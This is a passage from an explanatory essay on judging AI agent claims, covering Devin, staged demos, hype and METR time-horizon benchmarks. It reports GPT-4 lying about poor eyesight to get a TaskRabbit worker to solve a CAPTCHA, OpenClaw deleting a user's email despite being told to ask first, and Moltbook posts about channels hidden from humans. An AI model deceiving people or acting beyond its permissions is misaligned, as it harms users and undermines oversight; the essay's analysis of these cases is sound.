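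The lab's choice of tools may have contributed to the failures. At least six of the fourteen involved FastHTML or nbdev, which Answer.AI develops. FastHTML had come out only in 2024, so the models behind Devin had probably been trained on little code that used it. Husain wrote that Devin struggled with such tools even with plenty of documentation, and that this had not been a problem with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, where the user steers in smaller steps. Other companies might have had better results with Devin, particularly if they used common tools.

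If the twenty tasks had been a random sample, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. That is enough to conclude that Devin could not do most of this lab's work, but the 15% repeated in news reports is a very rough figure. Some of the tasks, such as a request to suggest improvements to an app, were vaguer than Cognition recommended, but at launch Cognition had promised that Devin could do much more than small, well-specified jobs. Whitaker objected that he could do the tasks small enough for Devin faster himself, and that Devin would probably fail at the larger ones, where it might have saved time.

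### Devin's later record

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge or reject. Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) reports that maintainers merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier, and that Devin by then made about a third of the changes to the company's own web app. Cognition recommends Devin for clearly specified work that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. The company also admits that Devin cannot handle an ambiguous project from start to finish and usually does worse when the user adds requirements along the way. Both weaknesses fit what Answer.AI had found.

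The outside figures come from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined requests that someone other than their creator had reviewed or commented on. Devin's acceptance rate rose from about 60% to about 80% over 32 weeks, with large weekly swings, while none of the four other agents improved steadily. On bug fixes, Devin's rate was 45.6%, compared with 83.0% for OpenAI's Codex. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) counted all closed requests in popular Python projects and found a much lower acceptance rate for Devin.

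| Source | Pull requests counted | Period | Share merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Devin's own, as counted by the company | Year to November 2025 | 67% |
| Pinna and colleagues | 2,252 with outside review or comment | December 2024 to July 2025 | 61.6% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | 1,355 in Python projects | November 2024 to November 2025 | 38% |

Much of the gap between the two outside figures probably comes from the requirement for outside comment, which removes requests that someone closed without discussion. Many of those may have been poor or unwanted. The projects also differed. After allowing for differences between repositories, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues put Devin's chance of a merge at 43%, the lowest of five agents, while maintainers merged about 85% of requests from people. They noted that projects using Devin tended to be less popular, which may also have affected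 the result. Cognition's 67% is consistent with the more favourable study, but its customers work largely in private code, where outsiders cannot count merges.

Maintainers can also merge code that later turns out to be bad. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed merged code until the end of 2025 and found that other programmers changed Devin's lines about as soon as they changed lines written by people in the same projects. This is decent evidence that maintainers weren't accepting code they soon had to replace, although it leaves out the code they rejected. The team also checked 64 of Devin's merged requests by hand and found that the agent had made substantial changes in all but one, so people were not secretly doing its work.

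Cognition (2026) announced on 3 December that its annualised revenue had passed $1.4 billion, up from nearly $900 million in September, and that the number of Devin's pull requests merged each day had risen by 95% in the same period. The bank Citi had given Devin to 14,000 engineers. The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* also reports surging revenue. Large organisations are evidently finding uses for the product. But the number of merged requests can double because twice as many people are using Devin, even if it succeeds no more often. The outside counts above end in November 2025, so they can't establish how reliable the current version is.

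### Editing, hidden labour and an unfinished browser

The main fault in Google's demonstration of its Gemini model was the editing. The video, which introduced the model in December 2023, showed a person drawing pictures, playing games with cups and making hand gestures while Gemini appeared to watch and immediately reply aloud. In a note under the video, Google said it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. The note omitted that the model had been given still images and typed prompts, a fact Google confirmed to the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson.

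In the video, the model watches a hand make three shapes and recognises rock, paper, scissors. According to Google's own post for developers, staff actually gave the model three photographs of the hand together, asked what the person was doing, and added the hint that it was a game. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, replied to critics that the prompts and outputs were real, though shortened, and that the video illustrated what such a product could look like. That defence is accurate about the model's answers but not about the live conversation, the most striking part of the video. The video was misleading about what existed at the time, though Google did release spoken conversation about live camera images to Gemini users in 2025.

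Customers of the shopping app Nate had no comparable way to check how their purchases were made. The app offered to complete purchases on any retailer's website, and its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that its AI did this without human intervention, except in unusual cases. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million while the automation rate was effectively zero and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Press reports in 2022 had already put the share of manual purchases in 2021 at between 60% and 100%.

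Nate's customers received their goods whether software or a contractor had filled in the checkout form. Repeated testing would expose an unreliable agent, but it might have made Nate's app look better, because people are good at handling unfamiliar checkout pages. The decisive evidence was in the company's internal records, and outsiders rarely see such records without a leak or a legal order.

Cursor, by contrast, published its code, which allowed others to challenge its claims. In January 2026, the company said that in an experiment, hundreds of agents had worked on a web browser for about a week and written more than a million lines of code. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said the rendering engine was built "from scratch", including the part that reads HTML, the language of web pages. He added that the browser "kind of" worked but was far from matching established ones.

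Programmers who downloaded the code could not compile it into a program that runs. One of them tried the hundred most recent versions and reported that none compiled cleanly. Others found that the browser used libraries from Servo, an existing open-source browser engine, to read HTML and CSS, the language that controls how a page looks. This contradicted the claim that the browser was built "from scratch", at least for those parts.

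Wilson Lin, the engineer who ran the experiment, explained that the agents had chosen the libraries themselves and that the system tolerated a small number of errors at any time, because stopping every agent to fix each one would have slowed the work too much. That was reasonable for an experiment, but Cursor should have published a version that others could run before announcing a browser, and the critics were right about that. Cursor repaired the code within days. The developer Simon Willison then got it working and found that it displayed real pages recognisably, though with obvious faults, which showed that the agents had produced something usable despite some claims to the contrary.

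### A compiler published with its faults

Three weeks later, Anthropic published a similar project with much more of the information needed to judge it. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the company, had sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, which translates code written in the C language into instructions that a computer can run. They worked for two weeks without internet access. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. Carlini put the cost at just under $20,000 for nearly 2,000 sessions, and released the code.

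Carlini also lists the compiler's limitations. It relied on GCC, a long-established compiler, to compile a piece of code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own tools for the last stages of producing a program were still unreliable. Its programs ran slower than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. By the end, new features and fixes often broke things that already worked.

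The agents also had human help beyond the first prompt. Carlini built the tests they used to check their changes, and he stepped in when all sixteen got stuck on the same problem in Linux. His solution was to compile most of Linux with GCC and only some files with the new compiler, so that different agents could hunt for different bugs. This worked because there was already a correct compiler, GCC, to compare against. Most software projects have no such reference, so the result doesn't transfer easily to them.

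Outsiders still found faults. One of the first complaints on GitHub was that the compiler failed on "Hello, world", the usual first exercise for beginners, because on some machines it could not find the standard files that C programs depend on. Critics also noted that the model's training data must have included existing compilers. Neither point refutes Carlini's main claim that the agents had produced a compiler that could build Linux at a stated cost. The announcement had already conceded the largest weaknesses, so people mostly argued about how impressive the achievement was rather than whether it had happened.

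### What case reports can establish

A single case is enough to refute a specific claim if the evidence is as direct as the Upwork posting or Cursor's failed builds. Answer.AI's experience with Railway showed that users could not assume Devin would stop when a task was impossible.

Like the Replit and Operator incidents, though, these case reports do not show how common failures are. People tend to check the demonstrations they already doubt, and checks that find nothing wrong rarely get much attention. The proportion of famous demonstrations that were misleading is therefore a poor guide to the rest. Answer.AI's report is more useful than most because it counts every task, but it covers only one lab's tasks, tried with one version of one product.

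Product demonstrations are a poor way to measure the speed of progress. In January 2025, Devin was failing at small web projects, and thirteen months later a team of agents run by Nicholas Carlini wrote a compiler that could build Linux. These two results don't show how fast agents improved, because the conditions were so different. Carlini's agents had a $20,000 budget, tests prepared by an expert and a finished compiler to compare with, while Devin had a few messages from a busy colleague. Measuring the change would require giving successive agents the same tasks under the same conditions, including the tasks that the first agent failed.

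## How excitement about agents spread

Most people formed their expectations of agents without running one. They saw clips, headlines or funding announcements, which often left out the developers' warnings. Auto-GPT is a good example because many steps in its spread can be dated.

### From a repository to the news

On 30 March 2023, the day Richards uploaded the code, the project's Twitter account posted a demo. It called Auto-GPT an "experiment" but also told readers they could "give the AI whatever task you like". Gabor Soter quoted the tweet in a newsletter, *The Prompt Engineer*, and described the program as "a general tool that's got you covered", without using the word "experiment" outside the quotation.

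Karpathy, who later argued against relying on demonstrations, tweeted about such agents on 2 April. According to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet trends, Auto-GPT topped GitHub's worldwide trending list on 3 April, and the technology site Motherboard published an article about it on 4 April. Tech Newsday's *Significant Gravitas launches Auto-GPT* repeated the developer's warning about complex business settings and in the same sentence called the results on Twitter, which users had chosen to post, "impressive and helpful".

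Kahn's article for Fortune, published on 15 April, was careful but still raised expectations of agents. Near the top, he wrote that BabyAGI could plan and automatically carry out a campaign to gain Twitter followers. Further down, he explained that Nakajima's original version did not act on its responses. The headline was a question about whether readers should be scared, and Kahn soon answered that BabyAGI was "not quite as scary as it sounds". The last paragraph included a caution from the investor Nathan Benaich that nobody yet knew how robust these agents were.

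Investors were putting money into AI startups before Auto-GPT appeared. Kahn reported that Adept, a startup building AI assistants, had already raised $415 million, and that Inflection had raised $225 million and was seeking up to $675 million more. Auto-GPT was only a few weeks old at the time, so it can't explain those sums, but it later attracted investment too. Richards's company raised $12 million in October 2023, and Redpoint's *AutoGPT* confirms that the venture firm invested in the company's seed round that year.

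### What stars, views and funding measure

| Date | Auto-GPT's GitHub stars |
|---|---|
| 14 April 2023 | 59,090 |
| 15 April 2023 | 67,717 |
| 21 April 2023 | more than 100,000 |
| October 2023 | 150,000 |
| 1 November 2026 | 187,900 |
| 27 November 2026 | 188,200 |

The two earliest figures come from daily lists in Tech Garden's *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2023), and the two latest from Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* and Trendshift's page of the same name. In April 2023, AutoGPT gained about 8,600 stars from one list to the next. In the 61 days to 27 November 2026, it gained 826, or fewer than 14 a day. Public interest had mostly faded by then, but the project's developers merged 1,412 changes to the code over the same 61 days.

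GitHub users can star a project with one click, without installing it. Forking a project, which copies its code to the user's own account, is slightly stronger evidence of use, and on 15 April Auto-GPT had about one fork for every seven stars. But a fork does not show that anyone ran the program or that it finished a task. A video view is even weaker evidence, because a clip can start playing automatically as someone scrolls past.

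Founders had reason to blur these distinctions. In *AgentGPT build configure and deploy autonomous AI agents in your browser*, an interview published by the venture firm Decibel, AgentGPT's founder called its adoption "simply phenomenal" and gave GitHub stars as the example. AutoGPT's lead open-source developer was a little more careful in a talk recorded by the conference series AI Engineer. He announced the 150,000th star to cheers, then said metrics were fun but the project meant more to him than a number.

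Funding reflects what investors hope to earn, which may have little to do with what they think a product can do today. An investor who gives a startup a 5% chance of returning fifty times the investment expects to get back two and a half times the investment on average, even while expecting the startup to fail. By the summer of 2024, Microsoft had hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff, and Amazon had hired several of Adept's founders.

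### Why a demonstration resembles a performance

A demonstration of new software has to show people using something that nobody uses yet, so the demonstrator acts out its use, with an invented or borrowed task and a user who already knows what to click. The demonstrator can follow the one path that works, fake an unfinished function, or lend the product personal credibility. None of this has to be dishonest, but it leaves out the confused first-time user with a messy task, and the product often fails in that situation.

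Rosental (2019), in *Formuler des promesses technologiques à l'aide de démos*, followed how two demonstrations were prepared and run, one at MIT's Media Lab and one at a Silicon Valley software firm. Both drew on techniques from theatre, advertising and film teasers, and both required a lot of money and organised effort. For *Demo or Die*, Johri (2016) did fieldwork in a corporate-style research and development laboratory, where inventors built shared stories around their prototypes to win support. The inventors relied on demonstrations although these had no formal role in how the laboratory evaluated work.

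Staging is harder to notice in a demonstration of an agent than in one of ordinary software, where the audience can see a person operating the program. An agent appears to operate itself, so viewers are likely to credit it with choices that somebody made before the recording began, such as how to word the request. Cognition made such a choice when it shortened the Upwork posting.

### How promises attract money and people

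Sociologists have studied such promises for decades, mostly in medicine and biotechnology. In *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, Pierre-Benoît Joly (2010) argues that a promise needs a pressing problem and a credible person offering to solve it. If enough people believe the promise, they bring money, skills and favourable rules, which can make it come true. Joly compares this with a run on a bank, where a false rumour of collapse can cause the collapse. Technologies also improve through use, because users find faults and other companies build compatible products. If nobody funds an alternative early on, its potential may never be known.

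BabyAGI attracted other developers, who gave it the ability to act. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2023), a member of the AutoGPT team linked the project's record growth in GitHub stars with news coverage and rising interest from large technology companies. That interest may have encouraged companies to train models as agents later. If so, the excitement of 2023 helped produce the agents that enthusiasts had announced too soon. It is unclear how much it helped, since Adept was already working on such systems in 2022.

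Joly also describes promoters' habit of calling a technology revolutionary when they speak to investors and ordinary when somebody raises a concern. Auto-GPT's description had its large promise and its warnings on the same page, so readers could take whichever suited them.

### Who sees the uncertainty

MacKenzie (1998) proposes in *The Certainty Trough* that uncertainty about a technology is lowest among people who use its results or support the programme but do not do the technical work. The people who build and test it are more uncertain because they know how many things can go wrong. Outsiders and competitors are also more uncertain. The "trough" is the dip in uncertainty between these two groups. MacKenzie draws on research that included missile guidance systems, and says it is an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most.

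Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, applied the idea to xenotransplantation, or transplanting animal organs into people. They interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives who remembered the early 1990s, when pig organ transplants had seemed close and one British company expected clinical trials in 1996. Almost everyone agreed that the hopes had been naive, but they disagreed about whether stem cells, the next great hope, would also disappoint. A kidney surgeon expected fewer obstacles, while a biotechnology researcher expected the "same brick walls" and said that people seeking money were under pressure to hype.

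The curve fits the spring of 2023 fairly well, because the developers were cautious while newsletter writers made extravagant promises. But Brown and Michael point out that a scientist is often also an entrepreneur, and may be cautious in the laboratory and certain in front of investors. Being close to the work therefore helps only if people are free to say what they know. Developers can also grow attached to their own systems and overlook faults that an outsider would spot.

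### What each side has to gain

Founders gain from expectations long before they have to meet them. Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs can profit from an early rise in share prices, while investors, patients and public bodies are usually harmed by later failure. Investors benefit from attention to the companies they already own, but this incentive does not determine what they write: Dan Chen's sceptical article about Auto-GPT came from a venture firm. Journalists need readers, and a question such as "Should we be scared?" attracts more of them than an explanation of how an agent processes text in a loop.

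AI laboratories compete for customers, staff and capital, so they benefit from announcing results quickly. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing those problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

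For people who warn about AI, a frightening demonstration can win support for regulation and research. A famous example appeared in OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4. The model pretended to have poor eyesight to persuade a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a test meant to keep out bots. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, carried out the model's actions in the browser and gave it some guidance. Many people nonetheless retold the story as a machine hiring a human on its own, which greatly exaggerated the model's independence, although the model did come up with the lie itself, and that was the worrying part.

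Professional sceptics also depend on an audience, and spectacular failures attract one. They may lose more by admitting that a system has improved than by missing the improvement. Warnings can also help sell products. Gartner (2025), a large research and consulting firm, ended its best-known warning about agents by promoting a conference and a report for clients called *Avoid Agentic AI Failure*.

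These motives are a reason to check a claim, but they can't show that it is false.

### What hype reveals about speed

In the usual account, excitement about a technology is followed by disappointment, then by slow and useful progress. Brown and Michael object that this reasoning is circular when people use it to judge how far along a technology is. Observers conclude from high hopes that a field is young, then predict disappointment because young fields have high hopes, so the prediction adds no separate information about the technology.

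Xenotransplantation shows how poor a guide to timing such a story can be. The company that foresaw trials in 1996 was wrong, and many specialists left the field. An observer in 2003 could have correctly called the early promises hype without learning anything about whether success would take ten years or fifty. In March 2024, surgeons in Boston transplanted a genetically modified pig kidney into a living patient.

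The gap was much shorter for AI and mathematics. Weil's claim about the Erdős problems was false, but a year later OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. People who took the false claim as evidence that AI could not do original mathematics were soon proved wrong, though those who believed Weil had no good grounds for doing so at the time. Because excitement can accompany fast progress, slow progress or none, measuring the pace requires evidence about what the systems can do.

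### Gartner's forecast and "agent washing"

In June 2025, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. It also accused many vendors of "agent washing", or selling chatbots, assistants and older automation software as agents. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors were "real".

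Gartner's announcement gives no method for either figure. The only data it includes come from a January 2025 poll of 3,412 people attending a webinar. Of these, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agentic AI, 42% had invested conservatively, 8% had not invested, and the rest were waiting or unsure. People who attend a Gartner webinar are not a random sample of businesses. The poll also asked about investment, so it can't support a forecast about cancellations. AlgeriaTech nevertheless reported that the forecast was "based on polling over 3,400 organizations", which made the sceptical claim sound more authoritative, much as retelling had done for Auto-GPT's promise.

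In the same announcement, Gartner also predicted that 33% of business software applications would include agentic AI by 2028. Two months later, it predicted that up to 40% would include agents for specific tasks by 2026. The two predictions may use different definitions. Readers could easily conclude that Gartner expected either collapse or rapid growth, depending on which figure they saw.

In *The Business of Expectations*, Pollock and Williams call firms of this kind "promissory organisations" and examine how accountable they are for different kinds of prediction. Gartner's "hype cycle" is a curve on which every technology climbs to a peak of expectations, falls into disillusionment and then recovers. Joly criticises it more sharply, arguing that if disappointment is a natural stage, nobody has to answer for the promises that caused it. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI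 Reveals* places agentic AI at the peak. It reports that 17% of organisations have deployed agents and that more than 60% expect to do so within two years.

The period covered by the cancellation forecast ends in a year. A Gartner analyst's talk in Tokyo in August 2026 prompted DIGITAL X, a Japanese business site, to repeat the forecast the following month. Blake (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance Gaps Risk $206.5B in Spend*, reports that Gartner stands by it and expects spending on agentic AI to rise by 139% in 2026, to $206.5 billion. Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, reports that more than half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals, but this finding covers all kinds of AI, and a firm that dropped one project out of twenty would count. Testing Gartner's forecast would require a list of agent projects and a record of what happened to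 each.

Even an accurate forecast of cancellations would be weak evidence about progress. If companies tripled their number of projects and then cancelled 40% of them, they would still have 80% more than they started with. Many of the cancelled projects would be cheap trials, which companies run partly to find out what to abandon.

### Moltbook and OpenClaw

Excitement about agents surged again in January 2026, as it had in 2023, but the models were now much more capable. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, had released a personal agent called Clawdbot in November 2025. He renamed it twice in late January, after Anthropic objected to the similarity to "Claude", and settled on OpenClaw. It ran on the user's own computer, took instructions through apps such as WhatsApp, and could handle email, calendars and files. Like Auto-GPT, it passed 100,000 GitHub stars soon after it became famous.

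On 28 January, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site where agents were supposed to post and people could only watch. Visitors saw agents apparently founding a religion, complaining about their owners and proposing channels that humans could not read. Karpathy called it the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent" thing he had seen recently. Within days, the site's counter showed about 1.5 million agents.

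Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that Moltbook had left its database open. The records linked those 1.5 million accounts to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 accounts each, and the site could not check whether an account belonged to an AI. Harlan Stewart looked into three widely shared screenshots about secret communication, although his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction and might have gained from leaving the story alone. Two of the screenshots led to accounts of people marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that did not exist.

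Ning Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, examined the timing of posts on Moltbook. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, so an agent tends to post regularly unless a person prompts it. Li could not trace any of six viral episodes to a clearly autonomous agent. Many agents did post without help, but a language model trained on plenty of science fiction can produce a forum conversation about machine religion without believing or planning anything.

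Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and announced that an independent foundation would look after OpenClaw. Meta bought Moltbook in March. People kept using OpenClaw for ordinary chores after the spectacle faded. They gave it access to real accounts and paid for the model usage, which is far better evidence of use than starring the project on GitHub.

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported in February that OpenClaw had started deleting her email although she had told it to ask first. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to summarise the history to fit it into the model's context window, and the summary left out her instruction.

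## Benchmarks with automatic scoring

A benchmark's designers, rather than whoever is giving the demonstration, choose the tasks and fix the scoring rule beforehand. Every system attempts the same tasks, and failures count towards its score. This is partly why Devin's SWE-bench score withstood scrutiny, while its demonstration on an Upwork job that Cognition had picked did not.

Even with automatic scoring, the designers decide which tasks to include, and tasks that a computer can score are not a random sample of the tasks in any job. Whoever runs the test picks the scaffold, the time limit and the number of attempts. A company can still cherry-pick by announcing only the benchmarks on which its new model did well. It can also train a model on tasks much like those in the benchmark, and the score may then rise faster than the model's ability at other tasks.

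Benchmarks also distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. Scores also fail to separate the best models once they solve nearly everything, which researchers call saturation. Most benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend, so Ho and colleagues joined many of them into one statistical scale. METR, the nonprofit whose data on GPT-5 appeared earlier, instead expresses its results in human working time.

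### SWE-bench

Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench in October 2023. Its 2,294 tasks come from twelve open-source Python projects, and each is based on an issue that programmers had already fixed. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue.

The benchmark then runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent has fixed the problem. Others passed both before and after, so they check whether the agent has broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if all of these tests pass.

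Scoring agents with SWE-bench's tests is cheap and repeatable, and nobody's opinion of the agent affects the result. But each task's tests were written for one particular fix. They may require a function name or the exact wording of an error message that the issue never mentions, so a correct solution can fail. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 programmers review 1,699 of the tasks, and they flagged about 61% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators published 500 of the sounder tasks as SWE-bench Verified. The tests can also be too lenient. Project maintainers who later reviewed passing solutions would have rejected many of them.

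The best score on the original benchmark was 1.96% in October 2023. By August 2025, GPT-5 was solving about 75% of the Verified tasks, a fast rise even allowing for the change of tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026, after finding that faulty tests explained many of the remaining failures and that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. The score also gives little indication of how difficult the solved tasks were, and it has almost no room left to rise.

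### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. They get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which a single very slow attempt skews less than it would an ordinary average. Where it has no usable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed.

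The January 2026 version of the suite has 228 tasks, which take from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. Looking up a fact takes a few minutes, and training a small AI model takes much longer. Before the main test, METR adjusts the scaffold on a separate, smaller set of tasks. The agent then attempts each task in the main set several times, and a program marks every run as a pass or a failure.

Next, METR fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length. The logarithm means that going from two minutes to four counts as the same step as going from two hours to four. In a March 2026 note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Alexander Barry gives a formula that is equivalent to

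p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the formula for p = 0.8 gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent has the following results.

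| Human time for the task | Runs passed | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 20% | 1 to 4 |

Making a task four times longer divides the odds of success by four, so β is 1. The 50% horizon is one hour and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. The same curve predicts success on about 6% (1/17) of 16-hour tasks, although the agent never attempted one.

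METR's software fits the curve by finding the h and β that make the observed results most probable. It gives less weight to tasks that have many similar ones in the suite. To estimate the margin of error, it repeatedly resamples the task families, tasks and runs at random and refits the curve.

METR originally put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong when the model came out. Together with the 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, that makes β about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 has roughly a two-thirds chance of completing a one-hour task and a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task.

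These figures measure how hard a task is, though people often misread them as the time an agent can work on its own. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than the human experts.

### From minutes to a working day

GPT-4, the model behind the best-known prototypes of 2023, had a time horizon of a few minutes. The table gives estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except for the last row, which comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

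| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

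The same GPT-5 agent has a longer horizon here than the familiar 2 hours and 17 minutes because METR had enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228.

The time horizon grew about 200-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every four and a half months for just under three years. METR's March 2025 paper had found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. On the new suite, the doubling time for the whole period was still about seven months, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

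Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative, but did not take the 12-hour figure literally. The suite had too few hard tasks left to tell strong models apart. In May, about three years after Auto-GPT, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

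### How far to trust the level

Such a chart can be wrong about the level of the horizons or about how quickly they double. An error in the level could mean that a model with a published horizon of 12 hours really has one of six. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the doubling time does not change. Most of the criticisms concern the level.

The most obvious weakness is the shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and none takes over 30, so there is little data for the upper end of a strong model's curve. When METR doubled the number of long tasks in January, from 14, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But a few tasks can still change a result substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mostly because the model had done so well on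 a few exercises in optimising code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised these exercises.

The human times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. According to Barry, 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. A task is more likely to end up among the longest if someone overestimated its length, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than they appear, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

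Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, but the standard formula for the curve also assigns almost no probability to such failures. Fitting them flattens the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Barry tested this by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

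Barry's results for Opus 4.6 show how much these choices matter.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 hours |
| Corrected for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

Every change lowers the estimate, and the lowest figure is barely inside the published interval. The correction for human times is very uncertain, and Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. METR had also mistakenly included a term in its fitting procedure that made the curves too shallow. Removing it that March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The first five rows of the earlier table predate that fix.

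Some corrections raise METR's time horizons. METR leaves out the people who failed a task, which makes the task look easier than it was. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR's professionals did not know the projects beforehand, so a "two-hour" task would often take less time for someone who works on the code every day.

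Estimates of the 80% horizon, the length of task an agent can complete with 80% reliability, deserve less trust than the 50% estimates. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) explains that two fitted numbers are too few to describe the top and bottom of the curve separately, so a model that improves on tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% figures are about ten times too long, because tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty and the hard ones pull the horizon down more than the easy ones push it up. Moss adds that this error would shift forecasts by no more than about a year. Barry's alternative curves, by contrast, lengthened the 80% horizons by up to a factor of two.

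If agents' time horizons double every four and a half months, an estimate that is double the true value is four and a half months ahead, and one that is ten times the true value is 15 months ahead. An error of a factor of two matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to give an agent a day's work in production, but much less to someone asking whether agents are improving quickly.

### What could change the trend

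Errors that affect old and new models differently change the doubling time. If Opus 4.6's horizon was really 5 hours and 20 minutes and GPT-4's was right, horizons doubled every 5.3 months between them instead of every 4.5. Growth would still be rapid, even though this assumes that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than double the true value.

ErnestScribbler looked for such errors more thoroughly, by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the human times were consistently wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias because METR had not released the necessary data. If stronger professionals tended to take on the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they would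 be for a typical professional, and METR's chart would understate the growth.

The choice of tasks altered the measured trend. When METR enlarged the suite in January, GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, so GPT-5's horizon went from about 26 times as long as GPT-4's to about 61 times. This shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it had no strict rule for selecting them. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore came from changing the test, though the old suite also showed faster growth in recent years.

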